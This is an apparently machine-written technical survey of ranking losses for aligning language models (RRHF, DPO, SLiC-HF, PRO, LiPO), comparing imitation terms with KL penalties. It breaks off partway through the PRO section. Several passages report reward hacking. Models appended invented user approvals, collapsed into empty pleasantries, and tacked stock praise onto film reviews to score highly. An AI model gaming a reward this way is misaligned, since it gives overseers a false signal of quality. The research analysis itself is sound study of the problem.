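# Ranking losses for aligning language models: RRHF, listwise losses, IPO, and whether a fine-tuning term or a KL penalty better prevents overfitting

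## How a model learns from ranked responses

Preference alignment is a stage of training that adjusts a language model, already able to write fluent text, towards the kinds of response that people like better. To produce the data, a person or an automatic scorer ranks several responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

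The first method to become standard was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a second model on the human rankings to score responses, then have the language model write responses and reinforce the ones that score well. This process is cumbersome because it requires loading four models and is sensitive to training settings (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Simpler methods drop the reinforcement learning and train directly on the ranked responses, using a loss (a number that training reduces). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known. RRHF orders responses by their probability, PRO and LiPO learn from a whole list at once, and IPO sets a bounded target for every preference.

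Researchers disagree about how to prevent overfitting in this kind of training. Some add a loss term that trains the model to imitate good responses, while others use a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to keep the model close to its starting point. They disagree partly because they use "overfitting" to mean several different failures.

### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

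$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that selects actions. Here the policy is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses. A response's probability is a product of many numbers below one, which makes it tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

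Each token adds a negative number to a response's total log-probability, so a method that compares raw totals would favour short responses simply because they are short. If the tokens average −2, a ten-token response has a total of −20 and a twenty-token response −40. RRHF and some other methods divide the total by the number of tokens, which gives −2 in both cases. However, these averages are no longer the log-probabilities of any distribution over whole responses.

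In this example, one prompt has three responses of ten tokens each, R1, R2 and R3, preferred in that order. Each response has a label, which is a graded score of its quality. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model, usually from just before preference training, and is used to measure how far the policy (the model being trained) has drifted. A response's log-ratio is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model.

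| Response | Label | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.9 | −20 | −19 | +1 |
| R2 | 0.6 | −18 | −18.5 | −0.5 |
| R3 | 0.1 | −24 | −25 | −1 |

Training has made R1 about 2.7 times as likely as it was ($e^{1}$), while R2 has lost about 39% of its probability and R3 about 63%. R2 is still more likely than R1 under the policy, with a log-probability of −18.5 against −19. The policy's probabilities therefore put the top two responses in the wrong order, although the changes since the reference model put all three in the right one. The losses differ in whether they use the probabilities or the changes. Dividing by length would not alter either order, because the responses are equally long.

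### From rankings to rewards

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and most later work treats this pipeline as the standard example. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote good responses and the language model learned to imitate them token by token. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own responses to a prompt. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$.

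To learn numbers from rankings, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. For pairs the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference of their rewards:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With the labels above as rewards, R1 beats R2 with probability $\sigma(0.3)\approx 0.57$ and R3 with probability $\sigma(0.8)\approx 0.69$. The reward model's loss on a pair is the negative log of the probability that the formula assigns to the recorded preference. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, and DPO relies on this.

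A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is six for four responses and 36 for nine. These pairs are strongly correlated. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented this.

The Plackett–Luce model treats the list as a whole. It pictures a person who picks the best response from the full set, then the best of what is left, and so on, each time with probability proportional to $e^{r}$:

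$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

In the example, R1 comes first with probability 0.46, and R2 then beats R3 with probability 0.62, so the order R1, R2, R3 has probability 0.28, compared with one in six if all orders were equally likely. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Both models assume that people's choices reflect a single scale of quality. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) regard this as a strong assumption in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) violate it.

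### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the last step of the pipeline the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

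averaged over prompts. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses that the policy itself produces. It is zero when the policy equals the reference model and positive otherwise. In practice the program subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio from the reward of each sampled response. At $\beta=0.1$, a sampled R1 would earn 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and a sampled R2 would earn 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without a restraint the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

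This objective has an exact solution. Put both parts under one expectation and collect terms, and it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of $\pi^*$ sum to one. Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

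A smaller $\beta$ allows the rewards to move the policy further from the reference model. Under the reference model, R2 is about 7.4 times as likely as R1. With the labels as rewards, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of R1 against R2 by $e^{0.3/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$ that factor is 1.35, so R2 remains 5.5 times as likely as R1. At $\beta=0.1$ the factor is about 20, so R1 becomes 2.7 times as likely as R2.

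### DPO: the same objective as a loss on pairs

The formula for $\pi^*$ is of little direct use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round and solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $h$ for the log-ratio of $y_w$ minus that of $y_l$, the log-ratio margin. The probability of the recorded preference is then $\sigma(\beta h)$. Put the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, take the negative log, and the result is the DPO loss:

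$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

DPO uses no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The policy's log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, serve as the reward. Making the same substitution in the Plackett–Luce formula gives a DPO loss for lists.

The margin for R1 over R2 is $h = 1 - (-0.5) = 1.5$. At $\beta=0.1$, $\beta h=0.15$ and $\sigma(0.15)\approx 0.537$, so the loss is about 0.62. Before training, the policy and reference model were identical, so $h$ was zero and the loss was $\log 2\approx 0.69$. The policy has moved in the right direction, but not far. To reproduce the 57% implied by the labels, $h$ would have to reach 3 at $\beta=0.1$, or 0.3 at $\beta=1$.

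A training step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, weighting both changes by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. The weight is largest for pairs that the implied reward ranks in the wrong order and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

Azar and colleagues restate the result that DPO and RLHF share an optimum when the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model is optimal. With finite data, neither condition is safe to assume, so the two methods may reach different solutions.

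### Imitation terms and KL control

Models can be fine-tuned on good responses at two points. The SFT stage comes before preference training and supplies the starting policy and usually the reference model. An SFT term adds $-\lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$ to the loss during preference training, where $\lambda$ is a weight, so every step also raises the probability of the chosen response. Papers also call it an NLL (negative log-likelihood) term or an imitation term. For R1, its value before weighting is 19, or 1.9 after dividing by length.

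A supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage and an SFT term in the loss can use the same text. When Rafailov and colleagues had no fine-tuned model available, they made one by fine-tuning on the preferred responses in the preference data, then ran DPO. This is still an SFT stage, because the DPO loss has no term that keeps the probability of those responses high. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues instead added an imitation term on ordinary pretraining text, to stop the model from getting worse on standard language benchmarks.

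RLHF has an explicit KL penalty, which the program estimates on the policy's own samples and subtracts from the reward. DPO controls KL implicitly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as entering through the use of the reference model. The log-ratios in DPO's loss come from a KL-penalised objective, but DPO training does not measure KL divergence.

In the example, the policy assigns R1, R2 and R3 a combined probability of about 15 billionths. The DPO loss on these pairs depends only on the policy's probabilities for these three responses, so two policies could have identical losses but very different KL divergences from the reference model. An explicit KL penalty instead averages over the responses the policy generates.

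In offline training, the set of responses is fixed in advance. In online training, the policy produces new responses as it learns, and a person or a reward model judges them. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods this way: standard DPO is offline, and RLHF with PPO is online. Offline methods depend on coverage, the extent to which the data contain the responses that the policy is likely to produce. If the policy drifts towards responses that nobody ranked, the offline data provide no direct evidence about them. Online training can extend coverage as the policy changes, but it requires judging new responses throughout training.

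### What "overfitting" can mean

In the ordinary machine-learning sense, a model overfits when its loss keeps falling on the training data but rises on held-out data. The InstructGPT models overfitted after one pass through the demonstrations, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that further passes raised both the scores the reward model gave them and people's ratings. The dispute over SFT terms and KL penalties is about other failures.

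Label overfitting is a fault in how a loss treats a single pair. Azar and colleagues imagine a response that people prefer to another 80% of the time. If only three independent judgements are recorded, all three will favour it about half the time, making the preference in the data 100%. Under DPO at $\beta=0.1$, an 80% preference gives an optimal margin of about 14. For a 100% preference, no finite margin is optimal, because $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ keeps falling as the margin $h$ grows, and the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$. Such cases must be common, since InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time and a pair with a single judgement always looks unanimous.

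*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as a regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward, which represents the quality of the policy's responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then optimised against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell. Noisy labels cannot explain the fall, because the gold model always labelled the response it scored higher as the better one. The score fell because the proxies tracked it only up to a point. DPO has no separate proxy, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from the reinforcement-learning experiments also fitted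 DPO-style methods, with GPT-4-judged win rates in place of the gold score.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preference loss falls but the preferred responses become less likely. Suppose training had taken the log-probability of R1 from −20 to −22 and that of R2 from −18 to −23. The log-ratios would be −2 and −5, the margin 3 and the DPO loss 0.55, which is better than the 0.62 above, but R1 would have lost 86% of its probability. That probability may go to responses as good as R1, which does little harm, or to much worse ones. When Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. Displacement does not require the margin to grow without limit. A margin of 3 is modest, and the team found similar displacement when they replaced DPO with IPO,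 whose target margin is finite.

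## RRHF: ordering responses by their probability

RRHF trains a language model to give better responses a higher probability than worse ones. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler replacement for the PPO stage of RLHF. Unlike DPO, RRHF has no reference model in its loss, so it compares responses by their current probabilities, regardless of how much training has changed them.

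### The two parts of the loss

For each prompt, the developers first collect $k$ responses, which can come from the model itself, other language models or people. Some of the responses can be bad. A reward model or a human judge then gives each response $y_i$ a score $r_i$. The loss uses only the order of the scores, so a small difference between two scores counts as much as a large one.

During training, the program computes each response's average log-probability per token under the policy and adds up a penalty for every pair in the wrong order:

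$$p_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}}=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\;p_i-p_j)$$

This kind of penalty is called a hinge loss. It is zero when the better response already has the higher average, and otherwise equals the gap between the two averages. To this, Yuan and colleagues add an SFT term on the response with the highest score, $y_{\mathrm{best}}$:

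$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRHF}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}}-\sum_t\log\pi(y_{\mathrm{best},t}\mid x,y_{\mathrm{best},<t})$$

In the running example, the averages for R1, R2 and R3 are −1.9, −1.85 and −2.5. R3 is correctly below the other two, so the only penalty is 0.05, from the pair R1 and R2. The SFT part is R1's total negative log-probability, 19, so the total loss is 19.05.

The sizes of the two gradients matter more than the sizes of the two losses. If R1's total log-probability rises by a small amount, the SFT part falls by the same amount, but the ranking part falls by only a tenth as much because it divides the log-probability by R1's ten tokens. The SFT gradient on R1 is therefore ten times the ranking gradient. In general, this ratio is the length of the best response divided by the number of responses wrongly ranked above it. For a 128-token response ranked below all five of its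 competitors, the ratio would still be about 26.

This calculation follows the published formula, which sums the SFT term over tokens. Supervised fine-tuning code often averages over tokens instead, which would make the two pulls on R1 equal. The choice matters when reimplementing RRHF because it changes the balance between imitation and ranking by a factor equal to the response's length.

The ranking part cannot cause label overfitting by itself, because its gradient is zero once a pair is in order. The SFT part keeps raising the probability of the best response towards one even after that, but it also guards against likelihood displacement. In the earlier example of displacement, RRHF's ranking loss would have fallen from 0.2 to zero, just as the DPO loss fell. But the SFT loss would have risen from 20 to 22, so the total RRHF loss would have increased.

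### BRIO and SLiC-HF

The ranking part of RRHF comes from work on summarising news articles. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used BART, a standard summarisation model, to produce pairs of summaries of different quality. BART gave the better summary the higher probability only 55% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning had taught it to imitate the human-written summary for each article, which provides no information about how to rank two imperfect summaries.

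Liu and colleagues ranked the model's own summaries by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the human summary, and trained the model with a hinge loss on the summaries' length-adjusted log-probabilities. The margin grows in proportion to the difference in rank, so the margin required between the best and third-best summaries is twice that between the best and second-best. They combined this loss with a cross-entropy loss on the human summary, which is the same kind of imitation loss as RRHF's SFT term.

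They also varied the weight on the ranking loss. With no ranking loss, BART's ROUGE-1 score on a set of CNN and Daily Mail articles was 44.29. It rose to 46.01 at a weight of 1 and 47.78 at 100, then fell to 46.83 at 1,000. With the ranking loss alone, the model could score summaries but could no longer write them. A loss on whole-sequence averages does little to control how the model spreads probability among the tokens. In preliminary experiments with RRHF, Yuan and colleagues found that ranking weights of 10 and 100 made results worse, so they left the two losses unweighted. They also dropped the margin because they got good results without it and tuning it took time.

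Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied a similar idea to human preferences in the same year as RRHF. Their loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC\text{-}HF}}=\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi(y_{\mathrm{target}}\mid x)$$

It compares total log-probabilities, without dividing by length, and uses a fixed margin $\delta$, which was set to 1 in the experiments. For R1 and R2, the ranking part is 1 + 19 − 18.5 = 1.5. It stays above zero until R1 is about 2.7 times as likely as R2, whereas RRHF's ranking part reaches zero once the two responses' scores are equal. The LiPO paper later compared hinge losses with smoother ones.

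| Loss | Quantity compared | Margin | Response to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | Log-probability, adjusted for length | Grows with difference in rank | Human-written summary |
| SLiC-HF | Total log-probability | Fixed | Human-written summary or best-ranked sample |
| RRHF | Log-probability per token | None | Highest-scoring response |

Zhao and colleagues argue that the imitation term can replace a KL penalty because it encourages the model to stay close to its fine-tuned starting point without requiring a second copy of the weights in memory. They add that a KL term performed similarly in earlier work on the same loss.

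The SLiC-HF paper tested two imitation targets on summaries of Reddit posts. The fine-tuned model wrote eight summaries per post, and a separate ranking model ordered them. When the target was the human-written summary, the ranking model preferred the trained model's summaries to the human ones 86.2% of the time. When the target was the best-ranked sample, it preferred them 85.5% of the time. The starting model scored 45%, and further fine-tuning on the best samples, with no ranking loss, reached 65%. The same ranking model ordered the training samples and judged the results, but human raters agreed with it about the main result. They compared four summaries of each of 100 posts and chose the SLiC-HF one as the best 73% of the time.

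The choice of target made little difference in an experiment where all the samples came from a frozen model. A frozen model cannot learn to exploit the ranking model's mistakes, so even the best-ranked sample was likely to be reasonable. A second version of SLiC-HF was less stable. It trained directly on human-labelled pairs of summaries from other models, with human-written summaries as the imitation target. The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer despite the imitation term, and Zhao and colleagues had to use the ranking model to pick a checkpoint before they became too long.

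### The Helpful and Harmless experiments

Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains conversations in which people had marked one of two replies as better. They started from three models with seven billion parameters: LLaMA, which had no instruction training; Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions; and a version of Alpaca fine-tuned further on the dataset's preferred replies. For each prompt, they usually trained on six responses, four sampled from the starting model and two from the dataset. A publicly available reward model ranked all six.

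The RRHF experiments generated responses in three ways. Beam search keeps the few most probable partial responses at each step, so its results tend to be similar. Diverse beam search penalises this similarity. Top-p sampling draws tokens at random from the most probable ones. The table gives average rewards for diverse beam search. Higher rewards are better, but the scale's zero point has no meaning.

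| Starting model | Before training | PPO | RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca, fine-tuned further | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

With top-p sampling, Alpaca trained with RRHF scored −0.96, slightly higher than with PPO. Training took four to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, and sampling took about as long. RRHF needed only one model in memory while the policy trained, compared with four for PPO.

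These results have two weaknesses as a comparison of methods. The same reward model ranked the training responses and scored the finished models, so part of any gain could reflect that model's biases. The PPO runs also used settings that an open-source library had published for a different six-billion-parameter model, and more tuning might have improved them. In a human evaluation with 100 comparisons per pair of systems, RRHF beat PPO in 27, lost in 25 and tied in 48, which is no detectable difference. Against the dataset's own preferred replies, it won 59 and lost 11. The raters were not very consistent, with two of them agreeing on about 58% of the pairs they both judged.

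Yuan and colleagues tested the ranking loss by removing it from a run on Alpaca with plain beam search. The reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14. Alpaca started at −1.18, so imitating the best response accounted for only 0.04 of the 0.15 gain, and the ranking loss accounted for the rest. Training also made the policy's probabilities a usable measure of quality. On held-out pairs from the dataset, the trained model gave the preferred reply the higher average log-probability 62% of the time, compared with 45% for Alpaca and 46% for the PPO model. The reward model agreed with people on 68% of the pairs.

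### Learning the best of n samples

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simple way to use a reward model without further training. The language model writes $n$ responses to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. This works well but takes about $n$ times as much compute per answer. Alpaca reached a reward of −0.97 with four samples.

Yuan and colleagues argue that RRHF moves this selection into training. In most of their runs, the trained model's average reward on new prompts came close to the average reward of the best response in each training set:

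$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\approx\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_i r(x,y_i)\Big]$$

The published equation has the maximum outside the average, which would describe the best single source of responses, but the paper's measurements support the version above. The table shows the runs that started from Alpaca.

| Training responses | Mean reward | Mean reward of the best | Reward after training |
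|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset pair only | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Four diverse-beam samples only | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Beam samples and dataset pair | −1.31 | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| Diverse-beam samples and dataset pair | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Same, second round | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Same, third round | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

The first row is strong evidence for their account. The dataset's replies scored worse than Alpaca's own, and training on them lowered Alpaca from −1.18 to −1.31. Training on the same pairs raised LLaMA from −1.89 and the further fine-tuned Alpaca from −1.46, both to −1.31. The quality of the responses therefore determined the result, almost regardless of the starting model. This also explains why LLaMA, whose own samples were poor, did worst in the main comparison.

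For the second and third rounds, the team sampled from the model trained in the previous round. The reward of the best training responses rose from −0.95 to −0.65, but the reward on new prompts rose only from −1.02 to −0.94, probably because the model had learned to exploit the reward model. Some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote an imaginary exchange in which they asked whether the reply was harmless and helpful and a user said yes. The reward model gave higher rewards to responses with these exchanges. The team cut them off when testing but left them in the training responses, and reports that without the cut the test rewards would again have been close to the training maximum.

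If RRHF learns the best of $n$ samples, it also learns the reward model's mistakes about which sample is best. Gao and colleagues found the same overoptimisation in best-of-$n$ sampling as in reinforcement learning. When $n$ is small and the samples come from a sensible model, these mistakes can do only limited damage, because none of the responses is likely to be very strange. This is the best argument for Yuan and colleagues' claim that RRHF doesn't need a KL penalty. They reason that PPO needs one because it keeps sampling from a changing policy, while RRHF normally samples before training begins.

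However, training on fixed samples does not keep the policy near its starting point. One sign of drift is a change in perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text. In the diverse-beam run from LLaMA, perplexity rose from 21 to 67 without online sampling. With plain beam search, it fell to 17. Yuan and colleagues attribute LLaMA's larger changes to its lack of instruction training.

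### The online run

Yuan and colleagues also tried RRHF online. They started from Alpaca, replaced the sampling model with the current policy every 32 training steps and scored the new responses with the reward model. The average reward quickly rose to 0.34, far above the −1.03 of the offline run, while perplexity rose from about 15 to 63.78. The outputs they read were friendly messages with no content beyond thanks, pleasure at having helped and offers of more help.

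They then subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, as PPO does, with a coefficient of 0.01. The average reward was −0.86, still better than PPO's −1.03, and perplexity was 19.76. They considered this satisfactory, but the penalty required a reference model and another setting to tune, which RRHF was meant to avoid. Online training also took about 30 hours.

Both online runs used the full RRHF loss, so the SFT term was present throughout the collapse. The responses for every prompt also included the dataset's two replies, which humans had approved or rejected. These replies could not help much, because the SFT term trains the policy to imitate whichever response has the highest reward. Once the reward model scored an empty pleasantry above a real answer, the SFT term trained the policy to produce the pleasantry.

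Suppose the running example has a fourth response, R4, a ten-token pleasantry that the flawed reward model scores at 1.0, just above R1's 0.9. Its log-probability was −40 under the reference model and has already risen to −10 under the policy. RRHF now trains the policy to imitate R4. The ranking part adds no loss for pairs that include R4, because R4 has both the highest reward and the highest average log-probability, at −1.0 per token. Each step makes R4 more likely, so R4 and similar replies fill more of the next batch of samples.

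With a KL coefficient of 0.01, R4's log-ratio of 30 lowers its adjusted reward by 0.30, to 0.70. R1, with a log-ratio of 1, has an adjusted reward of 0.89 and becomes the best response. The SFT term now trains the model to imitate R1, and the ranking term includes a penalty of 0.9 because R4 is more likely per token than R1. In this design, the KL penalty works partly by changing which response the SFT term trains the model to imitate.

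The penalty does not make the reward model more accurate, and it takes effect late. R4 stays in first place until its log-ratio passes 11, when it is about 60,000 times as likely as under the reference model. With a coefficient of 0.1, R4 would lose first place at a log-ratio of 2, when it is about seven times as likely. If the reward model had overrated R4 by more, this would happen later in both cases.

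In this experiment, an SFT term on the highest-reward sample was not enough to prevent overoptimisation, but other SFT terms might be. A term that always imitated a trusted human reply would not have trained the policy to copy the pleasantry, although the ranking part would still have favoured it. The team did not test that version. They also did not report human ratings of the run with the KL penalty, so its score of −0.86 comes from the reward model that the policy had just learned to exploit.

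BRIO offers some evidence that a ranking loss can correct flaws in the imitation target when the ranking and the target come from partly different sources. About 3% of the human summaries in its news test set contain the phrase "click here", left over from web links. BART had learned to imitate such summaries and produced the phrase in 96 of its own. The BRIO model never did, although its training also included imitation of human summaries. Liu and colleagues think that candidates with the phrase rarely scored well on ROUGE, so the ranking loss made them less likely. In RRHF, the same scores determine both the ranking and the target, so neither can correct the other.

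The team repeated the online experiment on IMDB film reviews. GPT-2, a small model, completed partial reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive completions. Offline RRHF raised the reward from the fine-tuned model's 0.539 to 0.861 and lowered perplexity from 35.5 to 32.1. In the table, NLPO is a variant of PPO, and the KL coefficient is 0.1.

| Method | Reward, no KL | Reward, with KL | Perplexity, no KL | Perplexity, with KL |
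|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.796 | 0.626 | 42.9 | 35.0 |
| NLPO | 0.777 | 0.620 | 41.0 | 34.8 |
| Online RRHF | 0.990 | 0.635 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

The samples show that online RRHF without a KL penalty learned to add the same sentence to very different reviews, calling the film great and recommending it to anyone. It added this even to a review that had just compared the film to a failed medical experiment. The run still earned a nearly perfect reward, and its perplexity showed no loss of fluency because the repeated sentence is ordinary English. Perplexity is therefore limited evidence that the KL penalty repaired the online run on the Helpful and Harmless data.

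The KL penalty cut the reward on this task from 0.990 to 0.635, well below the 0.861 that RRHF reached offline with no penalty. Some of the lost reward did not reflect real quality, as the repeated sentence shows, but the team published no samples from the run with the penalty, so how much real quality was also lost is unknown.

### RRHF in later work

Recent papers mostly cite *RRHF* as an early step away from PPO. Yuan and colleagues removed PPO's value model, which estimates how well a partial response will turn out, and in offline training they also removed the reference model. They still needed a reward model or another judge to rank the samples. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) lists RRHF with DPO as a method that reduced dependence on reward models, but that description fits DPO better.

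In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) tested a modified RRHF on a modern model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They trained the model only on questions it had answered correctly in every sampled attempt, and ranked the correct solutions by quality. Their version of RRHF multiplies each pair's ranking penalty by $\sigma(r_j-r_i)$, so a large difference in score counts for more than a small one. In the running example, this would reduce the 0.05 penalty for R1 and R2 to about 0.03. Their version also puts an adjustable weight on the whole ranking term.

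The modified RRHF did best on long sums of additions and subtractions, solving 29.3% of the test problems per attempt when the ranking favoured solutions in which the model had been more certain of each token. The starting model solved 10.6%, supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions raised this to 19.4%, and the best DPO run reached 16.3%.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words, the results depended heavily on who ranked the solutions. The starting model scored 67.8%.

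| Source of the ranking | DPO | Modified RRHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model as judge | 75.5% | 70.3% |
| Model's own certainty | 71.2% | 70.5% |
| Random order | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| Model as its own judge | 69.3% | 55.4% |

The model judged its own solutions poorly, and its rankings had a slight negative correlation with the stronger judge's. DPO still improved a little when trained on them, while RRHF lost more than 12 points. Hiss and colleagues suggest that DPO's implicit KL control limited how much the model could change, whereas RRHF had only its SFT term to do this. They also suggest that RRHF may have absorbed more of the judge's bias because it fitted the order of all the solutions, while DPO trained on only the best and worst. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the methods differ in both respects.

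In these runs, RRHF's SFT term imitated only correct solutions, but this did not prevent a bad ranking from lowering the score. Even a random ranking lowered it by about three points, with the ranking term at only a tenth of its usual weight. Imitation was not harmful in general, since supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions without any ranking left the score almost unchanged at 68.1%.

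## PRO and LiPO: learning from the whole list

RRHF collects several responses to each prompt, but its ranking loss compares them two at a time. PRO and LiPO can compare the whole list at once, so the update to one response depends on all the others. Like RRHF, PRO restrains training with an SFT term and uses no reference model. LiPO instead scores responses by their log-ratios to a reference model, as DPO does, and has no SFT term.

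### What a list adds to its pairs

A ranking contains no more information about order than the full set of its pairs, since anyone who knows that R1 beat R2, R1 beat R3 and R2 beat R3 can write down the ranking. But the pairs are not independent. With the labels as rewards, three separate Bradley–Terry comparisons of R1, R2 and R3 would be circular about 22% of the time, which can't happen in a ranking. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, argue that ignoring this dependence makes pairwise training statistically less efficient.

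Developers also tend to discard most of the pairs. Tang and Feng (2025) point out in *Beyond Pairwise* that many academic studies score several responses with a reward model and then train on only the highest and the lowest. In the running example, this would leave out R2 and therefore the only comparison that the policy's own probabilities get wrong.

A labelled list also shows how far apart the responses are in quality. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two lists labelled (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). A loss that uses only the order treats both the same, although the second list is close to a three-way tie. Collecting lists is also efficient, because a rater reads the prompt once for all the responses.

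### PRO: each response against all those below it

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposed PRO. Its loss applies the Plackett–Luce formula to the policy's own probabilities, so each response competes with all those ranked below it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRO}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\log\frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n}e^{p_i}}-\lambda\log\pi(y_1\mid x)$$

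Here $y_1$ is the best of $n$ responses and $p_k$ is the average log-probability per token of the $k$-th best, the same quantity that RRHF compares. The last part is the SFT term.

In the running example, the averages are −1.9, −1.85 and −2.5. The formula gives R1 a 38% chance of coming first and R2 a 66% chance of then beating R3, so the ranking part is 0.96 + 0.42 = 1.38. A wider gap always lowers the ranking part a little more, so it can cause label overfitting, unlike RRHF's ranking part.

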